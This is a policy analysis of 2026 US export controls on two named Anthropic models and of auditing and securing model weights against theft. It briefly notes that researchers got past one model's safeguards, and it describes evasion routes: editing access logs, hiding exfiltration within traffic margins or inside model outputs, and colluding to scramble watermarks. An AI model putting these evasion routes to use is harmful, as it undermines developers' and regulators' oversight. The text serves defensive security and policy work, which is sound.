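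The exemption for published material gives companies only limited protection. Much of what a model produces restates things from public websites, and those answers are exempt. But a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. The ITAR recognise only certain channels of publication, such as bookshops and libraries, so something on a website may be exempt under the EAR but controlled under the ITAR. A private reply to one user is not itself a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

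The harder problem is that a company would have to make these judgments while the user waits. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and whether sharing it requires a licence then depends on who receives it and where. In Just Security's example, the same information may need no licence if it goes to a Canadian in Canada, may be a deemed export if it goes to a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden outright if it goes to a Russian in Russia. The model has to respond within seconds, and users can lie about who and where they are. A company could block whole fields of engineering, but it would lose many of the legitimate uses its customers pay for.

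Just Security therefore recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and stop expecting perfect compliance. In effect, this would replace a ban on every unlicensed transfer with a duty to take reasonable care. It seems to be the only version of an output control that a company could follow, but it would change export law considerably, since customs authorities do not normally excuse an exporter for losing track of a small share of its physical goods.

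Controlling outputs targets the harmful information itself, but it would miss a lot. Much of the help a weapons programme could get from a model is ordinary, such as debugging code or summarising papers, and is not required for any listed item. A model may also do harm without handing over any technology, for example by breaking into a network for the user. Output controls would also miss answers from stolen weights run abroad, because no American company would be sending them.

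### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners, who could use it for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and it disagreed with Anthropic about how serious the problem was. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent an export control letter when that failed. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks, which suggests that the aim was a delay.

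Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It gave the company less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company, privately and without advance public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how the Commerce Department has fairly often used such letters to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

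This licence requirement was far broader. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. An individual counted as a foreign person if they were neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

A chemical exporter that received such an order could hold its foreign shipments and keep supplying customers at home. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An order about foreigners therefore also cut off Americans, including people who used the models to find and fix security flaws.

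Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about diversion. But a risk from a few named countries is a strange reason to require a licence for a Briton or a Canadian, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

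Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the order in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the ECRA's interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology, what evidence pointed to military intelligence use, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that a different part of the department does such assessments.

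By then the order was no longer in force. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for releases. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because the partners using it were known organisations that the department could list in an annex, much as it would name the consignee on an ordinary export licence. It could not list the public in that way.

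On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for any "deemed export" of the models. So the department did not abandon its theory that access can be an export. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate with the voluntary system of early government access. President Trump had set up that system in a June executive order.

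### A named product and a general standard

The order identified the controlled items by their brand names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was clear enough for Anthropic to act on within hours, but it was useless to other developers because it gave no property of either model that they could check their own models against. It would also have been awkward to maintain, because if Anthropic had retrained one of the models and sold it under a new name, somebody would have had to decide whether it was still the same item.

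In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) describes two standards a government could use instead. Under an incremental-risk standard, a model is controlled only if it lets an adversary do materially more than other available tools already do. Under a capability standard, a model is controlled if it has the dangerous ability, even if other available tools have it too. Anthropic relied on the incremental-risk standard when it argued that rival models could do what the Amazon report described.

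Critics tend to underrate the capability standard. No one can recall an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is truly new may act too late. The standard is also easier to apply, because officials need to test only one model rather than keep up with every model in the world. Hoefer expects agencies to gradually adopt it for this reason. But nearly every advanced model has some ability an official could call sensitive, so the standard would cover most of the industry.

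The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests advanced models before release, but Hoefer says the government has no published rule about which test results lead to which restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that once the Commerce Department knows which technical features concern it, it could write such a rule by listing them under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that have no permanent entry yet. Developers would then at least know the threshold in advance.

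### Whether answering a prompt releases a model

All of this assumes that letting someone use a model counts as an export, and the order was weakest on this point.

The letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country and releasing them to a foreign person. Releasing them brings in the deemed-export rule, which treats a release inside the United States as an export to the country where the recipient most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. In a typical case, an engineer shows a foreign colleague the plans for a controlled machine. But when a user types a question to a hosted model and gets a reply, it is not obvious that providing the reply releases the model.

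Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to Fable 5 is not an export. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release must reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical or potential access to what is inside it. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

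The rules for ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. A foreign national in the United States can therefore have a complete working copy of some controlled programs without a deemed export, and a user of a hosted model gets much less than that.

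In advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software remotely is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not have restricted chatbot or API access.

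The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using on its models. If many answers together can transfer much of what makes a model valuable, the department could say that access amounts to a slow release. Hoefer mentions a report that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it this way, though the report had a single source and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

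Harvard Law Review responds that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, and that the rules exclude object code anyway. This answer works well for a foreign national living in California but less well for a user in Toronto, because the exclusion is part of the deemed-export rule, and sending a controlled program out of the country is an export whether it is source code or object code. The cloud opinions matter more for users abroad. The distillation argument is also too weak to support the order. Copying a model's abilities takes a very large number of queries, so the risk might justify a limit on bulk use, but not a licence requirement for one question from one foreigner.

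The department could instead argue that the models' outputs are the controlled item. Each answer reaches the user, so it is clearly released, and Rozenshtein considers it arguable that answers useful for cyberattacks are technology under the EAR. But the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers or any listed item that such answers would help someone develop or use. The "required" test depends on identifying such an item. Rozenshtein says that to justify a ban on all use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

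Anthropic had another possible defence in the exemption for published software, which Harvard Law Review calls plausible because the public could use Fable 5 so widely. This defence looks weaker than the argument about release and conflicts with it, because if users never receive the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic has published it to them.

Other laws would not obviously have served the government better. Sanctions law extends to services in a way the EAR do not, and the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. A separate order on information technology was written for imports.

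On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order. Legion is an American company with employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that it would also seek an injunction. The company argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The department withdrew the order a week later, while the case was still pending, and no ruling has been reported since. American courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, although they sometimes go ahead if the government could easily do the same thing again. Without a ruling, a company that received a similar letter would have to obey it or risk penalties by relying on a good but untested argument.

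### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on the same gap for other reasons. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they could not lawfully buy.

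Their speeches make the June order harder to defend. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that existing controls do not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo, speaking for the Democrats, said current law does not "explicitly" cover it. Critics of the order reasonably ask why Congress would need to grant a power the department already had. A court might not give this argument much weight, because what members say about a bill in 2026 is poor evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass laws merely to remove doubt.

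The House text covers access by any foreign person, over any network connection, to any item under the department's jurisdiction, if the Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If a hosted model is such an item, the text would cover most of what the June order tried to do. One of the bill's cosponsors, Michael Baumgartner, described it to the House as applying to persons of concern from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the bill the House passed contains no such limit.

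That limit does appear in a Senate bill of the same name, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced that December. It applies only to items on the Commerce Department's control list, only to users under those governments or companies with headquarters there, and only to access through a cloud infrastructure service, which means rented raw computing power and storage. The bill would therefore cover someone who rents chips to train a model but not someone who asks a hosted model a question. Its powers would expire after ten years.

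The choice between the two texts therefore determines whether a future Commerce Secretary could repeat the Anthropic order with a stronger legal basis. The legislation was still pending at the end of June 2026 and will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has addressed part of the sponsors' concern through a November 2026 rule on chips in data centres that sell computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule.

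Even the broad version would not solve the practical problem, because making access by a foreign person a regulated act does not help a provider identify which of its users are foreign. Under the House text, a company with no better means of checking would have the same choice Anthropic had in June. The Senate bill would be easier to comply with, because a cloud company that rents out large numbers of chips has fewer customers, bigger contracts and better reasons to find out who is paying.

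### China's draft list

China's commerce ministry took a different approach. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

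| Measure | Sending closed weights abroad | Use of a hosted model from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (never enforced) | Covered above 10²⁶ training operations | Not covered |
| June 2026 order (withdrawn) | Covered for two named models | Covered, on a disputed reading of the law |
| House bill | Left to existing export law | Covered if the Secretary finds a serious risk |
| Senate bill | Left to existing export law | Not covered, except for rented infrastructure |
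| China's draft | Covered when a company deploys a restricted model overseas | Not covered |

Chinese officials would thus control possession of a model but not its use, roughly as the United States did before June. This rule is much easier to follow than a control on use, because a company knows when it is installing a model in a foreign data centre and can apply for a licence first. It doesn't need to know the nationality of each person who types a question, and Chinese providers can keep selling access to foreign customers.

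The ministry said that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse, but the draft is poorly suited to that aim because a foreigner who wants a model's help with a weapon can ask for it through the website. The draft is better suited to keeping the technology in Chinese hands, since it would stop a company from giving a foreign partner a file that the partner could then copy. The ministry may still change the text. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

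## Auditing a model that has no physical inventory

A control on who may hold a model's weights, such as the one China has drafted, is useful only if somebody can check that nobody else has a copy. Nuclear inspectors have the most practice at this kind of check. Their main tool is material accountancy, which compares measured stocks with records. Chemical inspectors use it too. The method is less precise than people tend to assume, even for plutonium, and it cannot detect the theft of a file at all.

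### Material unaccounted for

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into areas and measures the nuclear material inside each one. Staff then record what enters and leaves, and at the end of the period, usually a year, they measure the contents again. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the IAEA gives the sum that comes next. In plain terms it is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

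Some plants handle only discrete items, such as fuel assemblies for a reactor. The difference between the material on their books and the material found should be zero, and inspectors investigate if it isn't. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to separate out the plutonium, handles liquids and powders. There the difference is almost never zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off. Inspectors therefore check whether ordinary measurement error could explain it. They also compare it with the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

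Japan's Rokkasho plant is the usual example of how badly those two numbers can fit together. It is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, although its completion has slipped repeatedly, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). A plant of that size handles around 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, by the figures that Bourgeois (2000), in *Fuel reprocessing*, gives for a similar French plant. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 per cent when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance:

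8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

The ordinary error is ten times the significant quantity.

That 80 kg is a standard deviation, so it can be used to estimate how large a theft inspectors could miss. If the errors follow a bell curve and inspectors will accept one false alarm in twenty years, they have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. A thief would have to take about 263 kg before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports an earlier estimate of 246 kg for Rokkasho, which implies slightly less plutonium passing through the plant.

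Closing the balance more often helps, because less plutonium passes through in each period. With monthly balances and the same 1 per cent error, the smallest detectable loss falls to about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and it doesn't account for plutonium left in pipes and pumps at the end of the month. A thief could also avoid detection by taking a little every month.

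Lyman, an industry critic at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes several discrepancies. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained plutonium had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator thought it was powder stuck inside the equipment. It spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing that equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the figure to less than 10 kg. At the Thorp plant in England, a broken pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting staff saw signs of the leak before any safety instrument detected it. So the method can eventually find a large loss, and when the figures look wrong, there is physical equipment to take apart and search.

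### Seals and cameras

The IAEA supplements material accounting with other checks. Measurement errors tend to be a fixed percentage of the amount measured, so larger plants have larger absolute errors, and IAEA guidance for designers of reprocessing plants recommends additional measures to compensate. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras over the routes that material could take. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but doesn't prevent it. Electronic seals also log each opening.

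The experts who planned Rokkasho's safeguards accepted from the start that measurement could not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity in time. According to Johnson and Ehinger's *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010), the safeguards relied mainly on continuous monitoring of the process instead. The plant has more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras.

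The two methods support each other. A worker may break a seal by accident, so when inspectors find a broken seal, they measure the material again to check whether any is missing. If a camera fails for a week, they can recount the fuel assemblies in the store and continue from the new count. A similar system for AI models would need a substitute for the recount.

### The balance after a theft

In a hypothetical case, a developer keeps three authorised copies of a model's weights and a thief copies one over the network. The table compares this with a theft of 8 kg from a plant like Rokkasho, using invented stock figures.

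| Entry | Plutonium plant | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 kg | 3 copies |
| Receipts | 8,000 kg | 0 |
| Shipments | 7,900 kg | 0 |
| Closing stock | 592 kg | 3 copies |
| Unaccounted for | 8 kg, with an error of 80 kg | 0, with no error |

In accounting terms, the thief made a fourth copy, which is an unrecorded receipt, and took it away, which is an unrecorded shipment, so the two cancel out. A plutonium balance would also miss this theft in most years, but only because the measurements are poor, and better instruments would make detection more likely. The model's balance is already exact. An auditor can run each file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if a single weight did, and correctly confirm that all three copies are present and unaltered even though the thief has the model.

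Plutonium thieves also have to hide the loss. The IAEA's list of their methods includes falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant while inspectors visit, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Each of these gives inspectors a chance to detect the theft. Someone who steals a file by copying it leaves the original in place, so there is no missing material to hide.

### Why nobody can verify a declaration of copies

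A government could instead order every holder to declare every copy. Inspectors would then have to check that the declared copies exist, which is easy, and that there are no others. The IAEA calls these the correctness and the completeness of a declaration, and it has found completeness much harder to verify. Its inspections once focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite these inspections, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The IAEA responded with wider powers of access, and it also receives tips from national intelligence agencies. The strengthened system has had no known major failure.

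Nuclear inspection succeeds partly because a secret weapons programme is hard to hide. The programme needs buildings, equipment and supplies, which satellites and spies can find, and inspectors can test wipes from a building for traces of nuclear material. A copy of a model can sit on an encrypted drive in a drawer and give off nothing. Running the copy is easier to detect, because a large model needs specialised chips and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) draws on earlier work to argue that regulators can detect and quantify computing power in ways they cannot with trained models. But a thief may wait years before running the model, or run it among thousands of ordinary jobs in a commercial data centre.

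Honest developers would also struggle to keep the declaration accurate. A company that serves many customers loads the weights onto many machines, and the number changes with demand. Engineers also keep backups, versions saved partway through training, and compressed versions whose hashes don't match the original's. By the time an inspector had read the list, it would be out of date for innocent reasons, and the inspector would have trouble telling those discrepancies from violations.

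Deletion is also hard to verify. The IAEA can stop tracking nuclear material once it has been consumed or diluted beyond practical recovery. A foreign partner whose licence has expired can wipe a drive in front of an official, but this proves only that one copy is gone, and the official has to take the partner's word that there are no others.

### Chemical sites and pathogen stocks

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly check whether members' declarations are correct. Inspectors can use a mass balance at a declared site to expose a lawful factory that supplies tonnes of material to a weapons programme, but they learn little from it about undeclared sites. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material when it joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors confirmed its destruction. Investigators from the treaty body later concluded that the Syrian air force had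 dropped sarin bombs in March 2017. The treaty lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but no government used that right in its first 25 years.

Pathogen registers are a closer match for models. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must keep an inventory of their long-term stocks and record where each is stored and who has used it. In 2009 the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, stopped most of its work to recount its collection of about 70,000 samples. It found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database. Five years later, workers clearing a storage room in Bethesda found smallpox vials from the 1950s that nobody knew were there.

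Even a perfect count would prove little, since a scientist can grow a new stock from a trace and leave the vial in place. But the register records who is responsible for each stock and who could have reached it, so investigators know whom to interview if a pathogen turns up where it shouldn't. Similarly, most of the substitutes available for AI models cannot show that every copy is where it belongs, but they can narrow down how one got out.

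### Registers of locations and access logs

Since a regulator cannot hope to count copies of the weights, it would do better to register the places where they may be kept. The developer would list those data centres and computer systems, and an inspector could arrive at short notice to check that they match their descriptions. The register cannot prove that there are no copies elsewhere, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer's honesty about that. The register's main use is legal, because if weights turn up outside the listed places, a prosecutor can show a breach without showing how they got there. Nuclear law has the same advantage, because a state breaks its agreement merely by holding material it should have declared.

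An access log records each time an account or program opens the file that holds the model's weights. If complete, it can show that only eleven accounts, say, read the weights in March. It identifies accounts, not people, so a thief using an engineer's stolen password appears as the engineer. It also misses anyone who reaches the file by a route the logging software doesn't cover, such as pulling a backup drive from a rack.

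The larger worry is that the administrators with the best access to the weights may also be able to edit the log. A well-known partial remedy is to include in each entry a hash of the one before it, and to send the latest hash to an outside party every few minutes. Anybody who later changes an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. This protects what the system recorded, but it doesn't help if somebody had already switched off the logging.

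Rokkasho's inspectors faced a similar problem because they shared instruments with the Japanese authorities and sometimes with the operator. Johnson and Ehinger write that inspectors needed assurance that data came from a known source and that nobody had altered, removed or substituted it. The inspectors also wanted outsiders to test every system for ways to tamper with it. They compared related readings, such as those from neighbouring tanks, and generally withheld their own results until the operator had made its declaration. Most of this carries over to software. A regulator could compare the access log with separate records from the storage hardware and the network, and could ask the developer for its account of events before revealing what those records show. Most of the shared instruments at Rokkasho had few such protections at first, and adding them later raised the cost considerably,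 which is a good reason to design the logs before training the model.

Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no device can resist every attacker. This is sensible for chips, because an inspector who finds a broken seal can count them again. It works less well for weights, because if a log has a six-hour gap, no later inspection can establish that nobody copied the file during that time. The doubt lasts as long as the model is dangerous. An auditor who arrives after training has finished has to take the whole earlier period on trust.

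### Monitoring outgoing data

Weights are large, and over a network they have to leave through connections that the developer can meter. Here something like material accountancy works again:

unexplained data = data sent out − recorded answers − known overhead

Suppose a provider sends 1,000 gigabytes a day to its customers and can match 99 per cent of it to recorded answers and routine traffic, leaving 10 gigabytes unexplained. A thief who stayed within that margin could remove a one-terabyte model in 100 days, or in 50 by first compressing the weights to half their size. As with plutonium, a patient thief can hide more in the measurement error at a busier site. But data meters can be nearly exact, so a provider can shrink the margin by keeping better records. A network that carries only short text answers should have very little traffic to explain.

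A good meter can therefore show that no full copy left quickly through the connections it covers. But someone could still carry out a drive, and a thief who controlled the model's answers could hide data in them so that the traffic matched the records. The regulator also has to trust whoever installs the meters and maps the connections, including the cloud company if the model runs on rented machines. An outside monitor that only counted bytes would not need to read customers' conversations, which should make companies more willing to accept it.

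### Security audits and digital forensics

An independent security audit examines a developer's defences without taking an inventory. The auditors read the access rules, interview staff and check settings, and they may hire people to try to steal the weights. If the attempt succeeds, the defences were inadequate. A failed attempt shows only that one team, with a certain budget and a few weeks, did not get in, and it cannot rule out a theft the year before. How much security a developer needs is a separate question from how an outsider can check it, and the checking depends heavily on the auditors' skill and on whether they can risk displeasing the company that pays them.

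In February 2005, the operator of the Thorp plant defended its accounting by saying that the plant's statistical systems were the most advanced in the world. A pipe there had already been leaking for months. Lyman points out that Euratom, the European inspectorate, apparently had its own access to the plant's data, and its officials had co-written a 2001 paper calling the plant's rapid accounting system "fully operational". An auditor who publicly vouches for a system has a reason not to find fault with it later. An AI auditor should get the raw logs directly, because the company's summary will mostly cover what the company noticed.

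Investigators use digital forensics once somebody suspects a theft or an unlicensed transfer. Export authorities see little of these transfers, so enforcement has to rely on methods such as specialised audits that use forensics to detect and prove violations, as SIPRI notes. Investigators copy the drives, recover deleted files and rebuild the sequence of connections. They can sometimes prove that a particular machine sent a particular file to a particular address. Finding no trace of a transfer is much weaker evidence that none took place, because a careful intruder erases traces and many companies delete old records to save space. Investigators also need someone to have preserved the evidence, and a court or a foreign government to let them reach the machine at the other end.

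Forensics can also identify a model that turns up elsewhere. Light fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a copy disguised this way still resembles its parent far more closely than two separately trained models resemble each other. But an investigator needs the suspect's weights to make the comparison. If the suspect offers the model only as a hosted service, the investigator has to infer its origin from its answers, and distillation can produce similar answers without any theft of weights.

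### Marks that identify a leaked copy

A developer that gives weights to several partners can make each copy slightly different. It can adjust a secret selection of the weights by amounts too small to affect performance, using a different pattern for each partner, or it can train each copy to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. Twenty yes-or-no differences could distinguish a million copies, but a real mark would use many more so that some survive compression and fine-tuning and a chance match is very unlikely.

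Two partners can attack such marks by comparing their copies and scrambling the weights that differ. Mathematicians have designed codes in which a mixture of several marks still points to at least one of the culprits. These marks have to be longer, but a model with billions of weights has plenty of room for them.

A developer can read a watermark only if it obtains a leaked copy. In January 2024, an anonymous account posted a model called Miqu online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark, but he did not say whether the company had used the watermark to trace the leak. If the leaker had kept the model private, the watermark would not have helped Mistral detect the leak. If a thief takes the developer's own master copy, watermarks on partners' copies do little beyond making the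 partners look less likely to be the source.

Developers should not hold the only key to the marks in partners' copies of the weights, because a developer that knows every partner's mark could put one into a file and blame that partner. A court should therefore want proof that an outside party recorded the marks before the leak. Even with that proof, a match identifies only the copy that leaked, and cannot show whether the partner sold the weights or had its network broken into.

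American investigators ran into this limit with a pathogen. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, the FBI compared rare mutations in the spores with samples from many laboratories and concluded that the spores came from a flask at Fort Detrick. More than a hundred people had access to the flask or material from it. A National Research Council review later found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. To link the flask to one scientist, the FBI relied partly on door records that showed him alone in the laboratory late at night. He died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

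## Preventing weight leaks and responding to them

Tracing a leak to its source does not remove the copies already in circulation. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which some homes have, can transfer the one-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model in about 2.2 hours. If everyone with the file passed it to one more person every 2.2 hours, one stolen copy would become 1,024 in less than a day, whereas 8 kg of stolen plutonium would still be 8 kg.

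### Losses with fifty holders

Suppose a government licenses 50 companies to hold a controlled item, and each company has a 1 per cent chance of losing its holding in any year. If the item is a chemical and the companies have equal shares, the expected loss is 1 per cent of the total stock each year. There is a fair chance that at least one company will lose its share, but each share is only a fiftieth of the total.

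If the item is a model's weights, every company holds all of it, so a single loss releases the whole capability. With *n* holders who each have a yearly chance *p* of a leak, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Therefore:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 50 holders has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Over five years it rises to about 92 per cent.

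| Yearly chance of a leak at each holder | 1 holder | 5 holders | 10 holders | 50 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |

Fifty companies that each have a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of leaking the weights are about as risky together as five companies at 1 per cent each. If each company's risk starts at 1 per cent, a regulator that wants to keep the total near 5 per cent can either make all fifty companies ten times safer or license only five of them. Licensing five is probably easier. In practice, the most careless holders add the most risk. If a developer with a 1 per cent risk gives the weights to a partner with a 10 per cent risk, the combined risk is nearly 11 per cent.

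The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but companies share software and cloud providers, so one break-in can expose several of them. If all fifty companies stored the weights with the same cloud provider, and the weights could leak only through a break-in there that exposed every copy, the chance of a leak would be 1 per cent. At the other extreme, if no two companies ever had a leak in the same year, the chance would be 50 per cent. However the companies' risks are linked, the chance lies between these two figures.

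This reverses a common rule for physical goods. Keeping a country's whole stock of a dangerous chemical in one warehouse is risky because one theft could take everything. With weights, a theft from any site takes everything, so one well-guarded site is better than fifty ordinary ones. But a shared site attracts more capable thieves, and its own risk of theft may be well above 1 per cent.

These percentages are only illustrations. Nobody has a reliable figure for *p*, since few thefts of weights are publicly known and a careful thief may leave no trace. *p* also depends on who is trying to steal the weights.

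### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
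|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
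| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Adding independent layers of security lowers the chance of theft, just as adding independent holders of the weights raises it. If a thief had a one-in-ten chance of getting past each layer, two layers would cut the chance of success to one in a hundred, and four to one in ten thousand. But if one administrator can switch off all four layers, they are little better than one. Layers also don't protect against theft by a route they don't cover. RAND warns that money spent on keeping hackers out of the network does not make up for weak physical security or a bribed employee.

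The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed about the upper ones. A few thought SL3 would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that developers must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that developers can ease this conflict by letting staff work with a model through restricted software, without giving them the weights file.

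The experts also argued about limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a large file, a low limit would make them slow to steal. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to leave, and at 100 kilobits per second it would take two and a half years. The lower rate carries only about 2,000 English words per second, which might suit a research group using a model internally but couldn't support a public service with millions of customers. A developer could set a higher limit for the public service, but a thief would then need less time.

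### Levels that developers have reached

Developers do not generally publish the security level they meet. The best available evidence is an informal estimate in *Security* (Thiergart, May 2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights. Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the main AI companies. She thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. In the same month, Anthropic announced stronger security for its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data could leave, but it did not claim to be safe from the most capable states.

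Developers may have improved their security since the May 2025 estimate, but they have probably not reached SL5, which RAND wrote in 2024 was not yet possible. The task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft starts with the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new security features in chips. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

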